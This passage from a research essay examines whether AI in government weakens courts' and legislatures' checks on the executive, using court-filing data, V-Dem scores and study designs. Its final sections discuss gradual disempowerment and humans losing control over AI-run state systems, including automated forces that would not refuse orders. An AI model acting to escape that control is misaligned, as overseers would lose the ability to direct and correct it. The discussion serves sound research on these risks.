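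This gives agencies a good reason to test their systems. But a judge who used to trust the agency's experts now trusts the auditors, and if they miss a fault, the presumption protects the faulty system. It therefore matters a lot who the auditors are. Caputo suggests audit units inside agencies, inspectors general, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) and a central reviewer, possibly in the White House budget office. Of these, only the GAO works for Congress. O'Keefe and colleagues list mass firings of inspectors general among recent strains on the American system, and a clean report is weaker evidence when the president can dismiss its author. O'Keefe and colleagues also ask whether judges should keep deferring to agencies at all if AI gives the courts comparable expertise.

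### People who sue with help from AI

The best evidence that AI is already helping people outside government comes from the US federal courts. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) counts civil cases, excluding prisoners' petitions, in which at least one side had no lawyer.

| Fiscal year | Self-represented cases | Share of civil cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–2022 (average) | 23,210 | about 11% |
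| 2023 | 27,370 | 11.4% |
| 2024 | 31,478 | 14.5% |
| 2025 | 41,490 | 16.8% |

The rise continued in 2026, with another 29,323 cases by May, according to eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026). Nearly all of the increase comes from plaintiffs, not defendants.

Shah and Levy don't claim to have proved that AI caused this, but they found signs of AI-written text in the complaints. They ran an AI-text detector on 200 complaints from each year, including some by lawyers. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022 and 18 per cent of those from early 2026.

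Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, used prisoners' petitions as a comparison, since a change in how courts work should affect both prisoners and other litigants. Self-representation outside prison rose by 6.6 percentage points relative to the prisoners' rate, or 5.7 points after an adjustment for earlier trends. One weakness of this comparison is that about 90 per cent of prisoners' cases already involved someone without a lawyer, so their rate had little room to rise. Even so, AI probably explains a large part of the increase outside prison. The increase came late, as more people began using chatbots, and was concentrated in cases where the plaintiff has to write a long complaint.

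But the increase is largely absent from cases in which courts review federal agencies. In Social Security appeals, the kind the disabled worker would bring, Zhang and colleagues found that the share of people without a lawyer fell from 6.4 per cent to 4.0 per cent. Lawyers take most of these cases for a capped fee, so claimants have less need to write their own papers. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, also found falls in Social Security and immigration cases. Claimants may be using AI at earlier stages, such as asking an agency to reconsider, which court statistics don't cover. Many of the new civil rights cases may also be against police or other officials. Still, checks on the executive have not increased as much as lawsuits overall.

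### Whether more filings bring more correction

AI seems to help people start a case more than it helps them win one. Cohen-Sasson looked for signs of AI drafting, such as very even sentence lengths and words that AI often uses, in complaints that people without lawyers had written from scratch. The flagged complaints cited more law than the others. Among cases that had ended, judges dismissed 61.1 per cent of the flagged ones and 53.6 per cent of the others, and the flagged plaintiffs were no more likely to win. This may be because AI brought in people with weaker cases, many of whom appeared to be suing for the first time, and not because it made any of the complaints worse.

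Shah and Levy found little change in how self-represented cases end. Outright wins stayed below 1 per cent, which Levy called "very, very, very rare" in MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*. But there were more cases, so similar percentages represent more people. Among cases that ended within six months of filing, settlements rose from about 390 a quarter to over 900, and dismissals from about 1,200 to over 2,500. Presumably, some of the people who settled got something they would not have received without suing.

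The backlog hasn't clearly grown. Courts finish about the same proportion of cases within six months as they did before the pandemic, but doing so takes much more work. By spring 2025, self-represented cases were producing 158 per cent more docket entries per court in their first six months, counting every motion, response and order. Congress decides how many federal judges there are, so courts can't absorb the extra work indefinitely.

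Courts corrected the government much more in the many cases over immigration detention. In summer 2025 the Department of Homeland Security decided that it had to detain nearly every noncitizen it arrested while their case proceeded. Detainees filed habeas corpus petitions, which ask a judge to decide whether a detention is lawful. Federal courts received 15,694 habeas petitions in the six months to 4 February 2026, according to ABA Journal's *Rising immigration-related caseload is ‘not sustainable,’ federal judges say*. Bloomberg Government's *ICE Detainees Successfully ‘Swarm’ Courts Seeking Due Process* (2025) reported that district judges were broadly rejecting the policy. By March as many as 400 judges had rejected it in about 4,400 cases, according to a Reuters count cited by Mother Jones (2026).

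Government policy, not AI, caused this surge in petitions. The petitions did better than most AI-drafted complaints because they raised the same strong legal point, which a judge could decide quickly after the first time. Some judges combined cases and ordered releases or bond hearings for whole groups, which let them handle more cases without new technology. Other people waited longer because of the surge. In June, Bloomberg Government's *Immigration Detention Cases Weigh on Courts, Months After Spike* (2026) described delayed civil cases and courts hiring extra staff.

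### Courts, legislatures and auditors as users

Judges have been trying AI for several years. *Artificial Intelligence and the Crises of Judicial Power* (Gentile, 2026) describes Chinese "smart courts" that have handled small civil claims since 2019 and reportedly reduced the backlog, and a Colombian judge who included an exchange with ChatGPT in a 2023 ruling on a child's right to health care. Handling small claims faster does little to check a government unless judges use the time saved to hear cases against it. Gentile doubts that AI can rescue courts whose authority is under attack, because that authority depends on people being able to take part in a case and contest the result.

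Courts can also damage their own authority by using AI, because a court that issues AI-generated reasons is badly placed to object when an agency does the same. In July 2025 two US federal judges had to withdraw or replace orders that were full of errors. One of the orders had blocked a Mississippi law on diversity programmes in schools. The judges later told the Senate that a clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity and an intern had used ChatGPT.

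Legislatures have more plans for AI than results. The US House of Representatives announced in September 2025 that it would give Microsoft's Copilot assistant to up to 6,000 staff, but the number of users doesn't show whether they examined any additional regulations. Caputo proposes that the GAO and Congress's research and budget offices run a tool that answers questions about the record behind any major rule, which sounds useful and fairly cheap.

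### Relative capacity

A single ratio can show whether the checkers are keeping up:

Relative capacity = matters an overseeing body can examine in a year ÷ matters the executive produces in a year

Unlike the effective review rate, which counts only what a body examines, relative capacity counts what it could examine. It therefore shows unused capacity, and it can also be applied to auditors and committees.

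Suppose a tribunal can hear 25,000 cases a year from an agency that makes a million decisions. Each case takes ten hours: six to read the file, two to hear the claimant and two to write the ruling. If AI halves the reading and writing time, a case takes six hours and the tribunal can hear about 41,700 a year. Whether it can then review a larger share of the agency's decisions depends on how many more decisions the agency makes.

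| | Before AI | Agency makes five times as many decisions | Agency makes 20% more decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency decisions | 1,000,000 | 5,000,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Possible hearings | 25,000 | 41,700 | 41,700 |
| Relative capacity | 2.5% | 0.8% | 3.5% |

The ratio rises only if the tribunal's capacity grows by a larger factor than the agency's output. That is difficult because hearings limit the tribunal but not an agency that decides cases by computer. Even if AI did all the reading and writing, each case would still need two hours with the claimant, so the tribunal could hear at most 125,000 cases. With the agency making five million decisions, that would only bring the ratio back to 2.5 per cent. The tribunal could decide cases on paper instead, but claimants would then lose the chance to explain errors in the file.

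Agencies won't always expand this much. The number of disabled workers doesn't depend on how fast an agency processes claims, so benefit claims should grow slowly, and AI could easily raise relative capacity there. The danger is greater where the agency starts the case, as with fines, tax audits and debts. Robodebt was meant to examine about fourteen times as many mismatches a year as staff had managed before, and no tribunal could have increased its hearings fourteenfold.

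The ratio also depends on whether a matter is a process or an individual decision. Sweden's 121 million automated decisions came from 112 processes. An auditor who tested 28 processes a year would cover them all in four years, but would never finish checking the decisions one by one. This is the best reason to take Caputo's optimism seriously, since automation creates faults shared by many decisions, and one good test can find them. People would still need their own appeals, because such a test won't catch a mistake about one person's salary.

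### Records, suppliers and the will to act

An AI tool that reads records is limited by what those records contain. Caputo acknowledges that agencies produce most of the material Congress uses to oversee them. In the humanities grants case, someone could have used the best model to read the government's first 27 documents and still not found out how DOGE chose the grants. Caputo also warns that an agency could build a public chatbot that stresses the benefits of its proposals and plays down the costs. Overseers therefore need the power to demand original files more than they need better summaries of what the agency hands over.

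Private suppliers can keep information from everyone, including the agency. Katyal (2022), in *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence*, recounts an older case from West Virginia, where a contractor's secret algorithm cut a severely disabled woman's yearly Medicaid funding from $130,000 to $72,000. She could no longer afford to stay in her family home. The court ruled for her because nobody had told her which factors the algorithm used or why it had reached that figure, and it did so without working out how the algorithm functioned. Judges can thus treat secrecy as a reason to rule against the government. Caputo adds that a supplier with real trade secrets could disclose them confidentially to the court and the claimant's experts.

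If a court or legislature buys the same AI product as the executive, it may repeat the executive's errors instead of catching them. Microsoft, for example, sells Copilot to both executive agencies and Congress. Suppose an agency's model misses an important document in 100 of 1,000 files. A tribunal using an unrelated model with the same error rate might miss the document in only 10 of those 100 files. If the tribunal uses the agency's model, it could miss the document in nearly all 100. Researchers can test for this by planting documents in a set of files and counting how often both systems miss the same one.

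An overseer that sees an abuse also has to want to stop it. O'Keefe and colleagues note how often Congress goes along with presidents who take over its powers, and Caputo accepts that AI can't make legislators supervise an agency if they would rather blame it. If a committee's staff used to find 20 problems a year and the committee acted on five, a tool that finds 200 changes nothing if the committee still acts on five. Researchers should therefore count the problems that an overseer gets corrected as well as those it finds. Australia's senators won changes to the aged care tool after hearing complaints from older people, which didn't require AI.

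## Telling the effect of AI apart from ordinary politics

A legislative committee may correct a smaller share of the problems its staff find because an AI tool turns up more problems than the committee can handle, or because the president's party has just won a majority on the committee. To learn whether AI shifts power between branches, researchers have to estimate how indicators such as this share would have changed without it. That is hard because elections, dismissals and budget fights also affect these indicators.

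### How experts score the checks on an executive

Political scientists already publish yearly scores for how far legislatures and courts check the executive. The best known come from the V-Dem Institute, a research centre at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. Its legislative and judicial constraints indices run from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning stronger checks.

V-Dem's scores start as the opinions of several experts, typically five, who rate each country on each question, usually on a scale from 0 to 4. Anyone can look up whether a legislature has the legal right to investigate the executive, but V-Dem points out that judging how far it actually does so takes someone who knows the country.

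The V-Dem Institute's *Structure of V-Dem Indices, Components, and Indicators* (2026) lists the questions behind each index. The legislative constraints index combines four questions: whether the legislature questions officials, whether it investigates the executive, whether opposition parties can take part in that work, and whether other bodies, such as auditors, look into official misconduct. The judicial constraints index combines five: whether the government respects the constitution, whether it obeys the highest court, whether it obeys the other courts, whether the highest court is independent, and whether the lower courts are.

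One expert's 3 may be another's 2, so V-Dem combines the ratings with a statistical model rather than simply averaging them. The model assumes that each country has a true level that nobody can observe, and estimates how strict and how reliable each expert is. To compare experts who know different countries, V-Dem has some of them rate several countries or score the same invented cases, called anchoring vignettes. Suppose one expert gives Norway a 2 and another gives Denmark a 3. If they also give the same invented legislature a 2 and a 3 respectively, the first expert is probably just stricter, and the model narrows the gap between the two countries. The model also gives less weight to experts whose ratings tend to move in the opposite direction from their colleagues'.

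V-Dem then combines the answers into indices. It publishes a best estimate for each, with a range that has a 68 per cent chance of containing the true value if the model is right. It treats a change as significant when the ranges for the two years don't overlap.

Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, score legislative constraints in the United States at 0.86 for 2024 and 0.61 for 2025, the lowest in more than a century. They describe this as a loss of one third, but it is 29 per cent. Judicial constraints fell much less, from 0.90 to 0.84. The scores for investigation by Congress and oversight by other bodies were among those that fell fastest. On a scale from 0 to 4, the first dropped from 3.7 in 2023 to 2.3 in 2025, and the second from 3.2 to 1.4.

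V-Dem's overall measure, the Liberal Democracy Index, adds elections and civil liberties to these checks. The US score fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025. V-Dem gives a range of 0.51 to 0.62 for 2025, and even the top of that range is well below the best estimate for 2024. Of the 25,464 yearly country scores V-Dem has calculated since 1789, only 36 show a larger one-year drop.

Two other organisations also lowered their ratings of American democracy for 2025, but by much less. According to Pew Research Center's *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America's democracy*, Freedom House lowered its score from 84 to 81 out of 100, and the Economist Intelligence Unit from 7.85 to 7.65 out of 10. All three ratings fell, but they use different questions and scales, so they don't establish how large the decline was.

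### Why the US scores can't be credited to AI

Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 with his party in control of Congress. That year he fired inspectors general at at least 17 agencies, and more than 300,000 employees left the federal government. His administration cancelled or redirected money that Congress had approved. He signed 225 executive orders, while Congress passed 49 laws, most of them minor. Nord and colleagues attribute the lower scores to events like these. Any expert who knew about them would have had reasons unrelated to AI to lower a rating.

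Federal agencies also reported far more uses of AI in 2025 than the year before. But one country in one year is a single case, and over a longer period the overall US score has followed changes of president, though imperfectly, much better than it has followed the spread of AI. In the figures that Pew Research Center reproduces, the score dropped from 0.83 to 0.75 in 2017, Trump's first year as president and more than five years before the public had ChatGPT. It then climbed from 0.73 in 2020 to 0.79 in 2023, when millions of people were using chatbots. It slipped to 0.75 in 2024, before Trump's return.

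The effect of AI is even harder to separate from ordinary politics in the case of DOGE, because the same small teams cut staff, cancelled grants and used AI. Comparing the agencies DOGE entered with other agencies would measure the effect of everything it did there, not just its use of AI.

In Sweden, by contrast, mass automation has evidently coexisted with strong checks on the executive, at least as V-Dem measures them. Swedish agencies were already issuing 121 million automated decisions a year in 2019, and in 2025 the country still had one of the three highest overall scores in the world, along with Denmark and Norway. But a steady score is weak evidence that automation has left the checks intact, because none of the nine questions behind the two constraints indices mentions automation. If a benefits agency started issuing refusals that nobody could contest, most experts on the country's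 legislature would have no reason to hear of it.

Yearly scores are also too coarse to match with the launch of a particular system. The Democratic Erosion Consortium's *DEED ACE Codebook v7 Fall2025* (2025) instead has researchers record individual events that weaken a court or legislature, with the month, actor and target of each. A researcher could compare those months with the dates when agencies switched systems on. However, the number of recorded events also depends on how many journalists are looking for them, and a quiet change of software settings may never be reported.

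### The dispute over expert ratings

The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng suspect that expert ratings of democracy partly reflect the tone of news coverage. They collected indicators that need little judgement, such as how often governing parties lose elections, what share of the vote winners receive, and whether constitutions set term limits. Expert-based indices showed a modest worldwide decline in democracy over about a decade, but most of Little and Meng's indicators hardly changed, including how often governing parties lost elections.

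Little and Meng accept that some countries have become less democratic and that leaders may have switched to methods that are harder to count. But they think experts' bias explains at least some of the difference. On their account, experts read more and more about democratic decline and then mark down the countries they rate.

Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues reply in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* that these indicators mostly measure elections, while today's leaders more often weaken courts, the press and civil society. A researcher who counts term limits would even record an improvement in Turkey, which adopted them under Erdoğan as part of centralising his authority.

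They also checked whether the experts had become more pessimistic in general. That should have lowered scores nearly everywhere, but between 2012 and 2022 only 32 countries clearly declined, 11 improved and more than 100 showed no significant change. Experts who had become harsher might also have lowered their earlier ratings, but fewer than 1.4 per cent changed any, and those who did were not consistently more negative. This second test is weak, since an expert with a new form to fill in has little reason to reopen an old one. Several members of the team help to run V-Dem, so they have a stake in the answer, but they concede that if all the experts on a country become stricter together, the statistical model probably can't correct for it.

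They also argue that even counting takes judgement. In one well-regarded dataset on elections, two people coding the same case agreed 83 per cent of the time on average, but only 58 per cent on the hardest question.

V-Dem researchers later tested the mood theory with an experiment on 334 V-Dem experts, 88 per cent of whom thought democracy had declined worldwide (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2025, *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*). The researchers registered their analysis in advance. Half of the experts, chosen at random, answered a question about democracy in the world before rating the trend in their own country, and the other half answered in the opposite order. If pessimism about the world lowers experts' ratings of their own countries, the first group should have given lower ratings.

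Experts who had just thought about global democracy gave slightly lower ratings than the others, averaging 0.31 against 0.35 on a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial improvement). The difference could easily be chance, as the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a fall of 0.11 to a rise of 0.02. The researchers also asked whether local restaurants had got better or worse, and thinking about global democracy first lowered those ratings by 0.08, which was statistically significant. They conclude that experts can keep their views of the world from affecting their ratings in their own subject, though not their ratings of restaurants.

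That is only partly reassuring. Only about a fifth of V-Dem's experts took part, and they selected themselves. One extra question can't make people who are already gloomy much gloomier, and the interval for democracy is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for restaurants. The experiment also concerned feelings about the world, whereas an American expert rating the United States in 2025 had feelings about the government being rated.

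Crasnow (2025), in *Objectivity of Measurement in Political Science*, argues that Little and Meng rely on a notion of objectivity that suits concepts like democracy poorly. Someone studying automation can choose between counts and human judgment on more practical grounds. Counts work well when the number is nearly the same as the concept, as with the days an agency takes to obey a court order. Assessing whether a tribunal examined a case properly requires judgment, because a two-minute hearing and a two-hour hearing each count as one.

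Researchers who use raters could check whether standards are drifting by having the raters also score invented cases, as V-Dem does. Suppose lawyers score a sample of an agency's refusal letters each year, along with the same ten invented letters. If the average score falls from 3.1 to 2.6 for the real letters and from 3.0 to 2.5 for the invented ones, the lawyers have become stricter and the agency's letters are about as good as before.

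### Designs that could isolate AI

Researchers have a better chance of isolating the effect of AI if they study one AI system at a time. A country provides one observation a year, which is affected by everything in the country's politics, while an agency with forty offices provides forty, all under the same president, legislature and courts.

The simplest design compares outcomes just before and just after an agency switches a system on. Hausman used this design to study ICE's detention tool and ran into its main weakness, which is that agencies rarely change only one thing at a time.

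New laws also make it hard to separate the effect of AI from that of ordinary politics. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) discusses a Kentucky law that required judges to give more weight to a risk score when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. An evaluation found that judges became more lenient overall, but that the scores had little or no effect on decisions about high-risk defendants, or about Black defendants in general. The evaluation measured the effect of a legislature telling judges to use a score, which may differ from the effect of the score alone.

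A staggered rollout gives researchers a comparison group. In 2006 Indiana signed a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract with IBM to automate the work of its welfare caseworkers, according to the Becker Friedman Institute, an economics centre at the University of Chicago. From late 2007, websites and call centres replaced face-to-face help county by county. The rollout had reached 59 of the 92 counties by 2009, when the state stopped it because the system worked badly.

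*Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (Wu and Meyer, 2023) compared the counties that got the automated system with those that didn't. A year after automation, enrolment had fallen by 15 per cent in food assistance, 24 per cent in cash aid for families and 4 per cent in Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. The recession and the state's politics affected both groups of counties, so they can't easily explain the difference between them.

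Staggered rollouts can mislead if researchers use early adopters as the comparison for later ones. Suppose one office adopts a system in 2026 and its review rate then falls by a percentage point every year. A second office adopts the system in 2028, and its rate also falls by a percentage point in the first year. The system appears to have had no effect on the second office, because the first office's rate fell just as much that year. The comparison should use only offices that haven't adopted the system yet.

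When an agency automates a programme everywhere at once, researchers can compare it with a similar programme still run by human officials. For example, they could compare an automated unemployment benefit with a housing benefit that serves many of the same people and sends appeals to the same tribunal. If no single programme is similar enough, they can use synthetic control, which combines several programmes in the proportions that best matched the automated one before the change. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* warns that such methods are especially vulnerable to faulty statistical assumptions, because agencies usually don't assign these systems at random.

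When an agency withdraws a system, researchers can test for its effect a second time. If the share of decisions that a tribunal examines fell when the system was introduced and recovers after it is withdrawn, coincidence is a less likely explanation. A failure to recover is harder to interpret, because people who have given up on a programme, or on appealing, may not return even after the agency brings back caseworkers. Four years after Indiana scrapped IBM's system, Medicaid enrolment was still 2 per cent lower in the counties that had used it.

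### A worked comparison

The standard calculation for these designs is difference-in-differences. Suppose an agency has forty offices, and in 2027 half of them start using AI to decide claims. In the same year, the legislature cuts the budget of the tribunal that hears appeals from all forty.

| Share of refusals that the tribunal examined | 2026 | 2028 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 offices that adopted the system | 6.0% | 3.5% | −2.5 points |
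| 20 offices that did not | 5.0% | 4.0% | −1.0 point |

A critic who looked only at the first row would blame AI for the whole fall of 2.5 points. But the rate fell by a point in the other offices too, presumably because of the budget cut. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes:

(3.5 − 6.0) − (4.0 − 5.0) = −1.5 points

On these figures, the system accounts for 60 per cent of the fall in the offices that adopted it, and the rest would have happened anyway.

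The calculation assumes that, without the system, the rate would have changed by the same amount in both groups. Nobody can observe that, but researchers can check whether the groups moved together in earlier years. If the rate in the adopting offices had already been falling by half a point a year relative to the others, that trend would account for one point of the 1.5-point estimate over two years. The estimate also depends on whether the change is measured in percentage points or as a proportion. The rate in the other offices fell by a fifth. If the adopters' rate would also have fallen by a fifth without the system, it would have ended at 4.8 per cent, and the estimated effect would shrink to 1.3 points.

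The comparison requires that nothing else changed at the same time in only one group. If the offices that adopted the system also got new managers with orders to discourage appeals, the estimate includes the managers' effect. Both groups must also keep counting refusals in the same way.

The assumption most likely to fail is that the system affects only the offices that use it. All forty offices share a tribunal. If the new system leads to more refusals and therefore more appeals, the queue gets longer for everyone, and the review rate falls in the other offices too. Suppose that 0.4 points of the other offices' one-point fall came from the longer queue and only 0.6 from the budget cut. The effect on the adopting offices would then be 1.9 points, rather than the estimated 1.5. Comparing regions with separate tribunals would avoid the problem.

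For the same reason, the method can't detect an effect that affects every office at once. If AI made a president bolder about ignoring Congress, all forty offices would change together and the calculation would give zero. Difference-in-differences can measure whether a particular system weakens a particular check, but not AI's total effect on the balance between president, Congress and courts.

With only forty offices, the gap could also be due to chance. To check, researchers can relabel twenty offices at random as "adopters", recalculate the gap, and repeat this a thousand times. If only ten of the random groupings produce a gap as large as the real one, chance is a poor explanation for it.

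### What researchers have measured so far

No published study appears to have used any of these designs to measure shifts in power between branches. Hausman measured detention, and Wu and Meyer measured how many people received benefits. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, describes a study in which judges who received a risk tool's recommendations followed them 70 per cent of the time. Their error rates in predicting who would reoffend did not differ significantly from those of judges without the tool. These studies are good evidence about individual decisions, but none of them measures whether a court or legislature found it harder to correct the executive.

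Indiana would be an easy place to start. If the state has kept its appeal records by county, researchers could reuse Wu and Meyer's comparison with different outcomes: appeals per thousand cancelled cases, the share of wrongly cancelled cases corrected on appeal, and the time the state took to restore benefits. IBM's system replaced caseworkers with websites and call centres, so the results would be about automation in general, but they would at least address whether power shifts between the branches of government.

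### How the evidence can mislead

Agencies often buy software because they are overwhelmed, so problems caused by the overload can look like effects of the software. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) compares six American systems, including New York's AI tool for detecting unemployment fraud, which began as a response to a crisis and gradually became permanent.

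Suppose a recession doubles an office's refusals while the tribunal hears the same number of appeals, so the share of refusals it examines falls from 4 per cent to 2 per cent. If the office bought an AI system as the recession began, a researcher comparing it with a quieter office would wrongly attribute the fall to the system. If the office instead bought the system when refusals were at their peak, refusals would later fall on their own and the review rate would recover, and the researcher would wrongly credit the system with the recovery.

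Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing offices whose caseloads grew equally fast. The comparison is stronger if the adoption date depended on something unrelated to the outcome, such as a contractor's installation schedule. An agency that has to introduce a system in stages could choose the order of its offices at random, at almost no cost, which would be close to a proper experiment.

The agency also holds most of the data. It can refuse access, as ICE did for years, or share records only with researchers it expects to reach favorable conclusions. Wu and Meyer had confidential records on nearly three million people, linked to their tax data, but the analyses they could repeat with public county totals gave nearly identical results. Monthly totals for each office would therefore often be enough, and an agency can publish those without exposing anyone's file. If the agency refuses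 access, researchers can still use the courts' own records of who sued and who won.

Publishing an indicator gives agencies a reason to manipulate it. Knutsen and colleagues describe a test for election fraud that checks the digits of reported results for suspicious patterns, because people who invent numbers tend to favour certain digits. Once researchers had discussed the test publicly, officials could learn to randomise the digits, which would make the test less useful.

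An agency could do much the same with the effective review rate. Suppose it refuses 100,000 claims and a tribunal examines 4,000 of the refusals, a rate of 4 per cent, and the legislature sets a target of 5 per cent. If the agency starts recording 20,000 of the refusals that nobody appealed as "applications withdrawn", the rate rises to 4,000 out of 80,000, or 5 per cent, though no more people have had a hearing. An agency with a 30-day target for obeying tribunal rulings could meet it by reopening each file on day 29 and refusing the claim again on a new ground.

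The first trick fails if an outside auditor counts everyone who applied and left without a benefit, however the agency records them. Auditors can also pick some of their indicators after the year has ended, so the agency doesn't know in advance which numbers to improve. Expert ratings also help, because a lawyer who represents claimants will notice 20,000 people being recorded as having withdrawn long before the official statistics look odd.

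### Patterns that separate the explanations

A single indicator can fit several explanations, so researchers have to look at how multiple indicators move together. The table gives the pattern to expect from executive aggrandizement, an agency that has simply become more efficient, overloaded courts, and a government that has become easier to check.

| Indicator | Aggrandizement | Plain efficiency | Overloaded courts | Improved accountability |
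|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to decide a claim | Any change | Shorter | Often shorter | Any change |
| Errors in a random sample of decisions | Same or more | Same or fewer | Any change | Fewer |
| Share of wrong decisions that courts and tribunals correct | Falls | Steady | Falls | Rises |
| Hearing capacity | Unused, or deliberately cut | Keeps up | Full, with a growing queue | Keeps up or has room to spare |
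| Letters that give the real reasons | Fewer | Steady | Steady | More |
| Time to obey court rulings | Longer | Steady | Steady | Shorter |
| Correction of the same fault for people who didn't sue | Rarer | Steady | Steady | More common |
| Systems disclosed to the legislature before launch | Fewer | Steady | Steady | More |

The table leaves out the share of appeals that succeed, because that share can fall just because people stop challenging bad decisions. Relative capacity would fall under overload but might not change under aggrandizement.

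Courts correct fewer wrong decisions both when they are overloaded and when an executive escapes them, so the rows on hearing capacity and obedience matter most for telling the two cases apart. Robodebt belongs in the aggrandizement column because the department ignored correct rulings, while the Canadian immigration cases look more like overload. Overload can also turn into aggrandizement. A government that knows about the backlog and blocks money for more judges has begun to benefit from it, and deciding when that has happened takes judgement.

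Researchers can't identify the cause from the pattern alone, because a determined government can produce every entry in the aggrandizement column without computers. They need to fill in the table twice, once for the offices that adopted the system and once for those that didn't.

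## What these measurements say about gradual disempowerment

When one branch of government escapes the checks of another, power moves from some people to others. The larger worry in gradual disempowerment is that people in general lose influence over the economy, culture and the state, step by step, as AI replaces human participation in all three. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) sets out this hypothesis in detail, without assuming that any AI system rebels or seeks power. Officials, companies and voters could produce the outcome through choices that each look sensible at the time.

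Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, and because institutions need people to do the work. They think the need for people may matter more, and that we overlook it because we have never seen a state without it. Court review and legislative oversight are forms of deliberate steering, so the measurements discussed so far mostly cover the first reason. Those measurements could hold steady for years while the state's need for people shrinks.

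### The argument about the state

The argument's premise is that states answer to people partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that this need pushed states to become more inclusive. They contrast such states with "rentier states", which rely on income such as oil revenue and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. Researchers could test the premise by tracking the share of each state's revenue that comes from people's work and checking whether V-Dem's scores for legislatures and courts fall after that share falls.

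Norway doesn't fit the premise easily, because it has both a large oil income and one of the three highest democracy scores in the world. But it was a democracy long before it found oil, and it still needs Norwegians to work, pay taxes and staff its ministries. Its example suggests that established institutions can survive a windfall, but neither Norway nor any other existing country can show what happens to a state that needs almost none of its people.

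The next premise is that AI reduces the state's need for people. If AI systems do most of the work, taxes on AI profits could replace taxes on wages. Police and soldiers can refuse orders or stand aside while others overthrow a government, and automated forces might do neither. The natural measurements are the share of government revenue that comes from taxes on wages and the number of people whose cooperation an agency needs for every thousand decisions, arrests or payments. Sweden has both mass automation and strong checks, which counts against the idea that checks weaken soon after an agency stops needing officials. However, caseworkers are a tiny fraction of the people the Swedish state depends on.

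Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI-run administration to become harder to understand, and suggest the complexity of legislation as one indicator. That is a poor measure of AI's effect, since American agencies were writing 200-page preambles without it. The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests a better measure, which is how well people can predict a system's behaviour. Each year an agency could give its officials 100 files and have them guess what the system will decide. If they guessed 85 correctly in 2027 and 60 in 2030, on files of similar difficulty, that would support Kulveit and colleagues' expectation. The humanities grants case is evidence against it, because ChatGPT's written answers were easier to examine than an official's thoughts would have been, though a judge who can reconstruct a past decision might still be unable to predict the next one.

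The last premise is that oversight comes to depend on further AI. If a decision is too complex for a person to review unaided, the reviewer will need another AI system, and someone will have to check that one too. To test this, researchers could plant errors in a set of files and have reviewers check some with AI and some without. If reviewers still find most of the errors without AI, then AI is saving them time, but if they find hardly any, the review depends on it. A reply to the forum post adds that such tests miss cases where overseers notice a fault but do nothing because they fear liability.

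Counting how much people use AI doesn't test any of these premises well. *Tracking AI Influence*, a public dashboard, collects indicators of AI's growing role in the economy, culture and the state. The forum post objects that such figures don't separate uses that give people more power from uses that take it away, and a programmer who has AI write all her code may well have gained power. The same objection applies to the US inventory.

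In *Who's in Charge?*, a study of people who use AI assistants, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) treat deference to an assistant as harmful only when it leads a person to false beliefs or to value judgements that aren't really her own. They study individuals, and describe the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues as more permanent and structural. No comparable standard exists for institutions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework to define gradual disempowerment clearly, even for military systems alone.

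### Concentration of power and loss of human control

"Losing control" can describe two different outcomes. The leaders of the executive might gain power over everyone else, which is a concentration of power among humans. Or ministers, judges and legislators might all lose the ability to direct the systems that run the state.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Control is always relative to who is in control and at what level. To be in control, a person or group must be able to change its goals, sense what is happening, decide and act. It also needs enough means to deal with obstacles, and subordinates whose goals fit its own.

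By this definition, the 2017 change to ICE's detention tool concentrated power, because the agency's leaders wanted more detention and got it. Suppose instead that a new minister orders staff to make such a system release low-risk people again. They change the setting, but releases don't rise, and nobody in the department can explain why. The supplier offers to retrain the model in fourteen months. Now the minister has lost control as well, and this can happen even if the system has no goals of its own. Chin and colleagues likewise point out that people can lose control through disruption alone, without AI gaining it.

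Suppliers complicate the distinction between concentration of power and loss of human control. If a supplier's managers could redirect the system tomorrow but prefer to charge for fourteen months of work, power has become concentrated in people outside the government. Humans have lost control of the system only if the supplier can't redirect it either.

| Indicator | Executive's leaders gain power | All branches lose control |
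|---|---|---|
| Ministers can find out why the system decides as it does | Yes | No |
| Time to carry out a minister's order to change it | Short | Long |
| Time to carry out a court's order to change it | Long | Long |
| Agency can work with the system switched off | Possibly | No |
| Agency can replace the supplier | Usually | No |

### Measuring reversibility and dependence

Reversal time is the number of days between a lawful order to change a policy built into software and when the agency's decisions reflect the change. Researchers should look at the decisions, because an agency can edit a setting without affecting outcomes. ICE changed its detention tool much faster for its own leaders than for a judge, which is the pattern of an executive gaining power. If ministers' orders also began to take years, the branches would all be losing control.

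A long reversal time isn't enough to establish disempowerment. Britain settled a dispute over railway gauges by statute in 1846, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička 2026) uses this example to show how early choices can lock in a technology. Changing the gauge today would be extremely expensive, but people understand what was chosen and what it would cost to undo. Ministers have lost more control when they can't find out what choices were built into an AI system or what it would cost to undo them. Before signing a contract, an agency could require the supplier to reverse a minor policy on a test copy of the system while the agency times the work.

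Fallback capacity shows how much an agency can do without a system:

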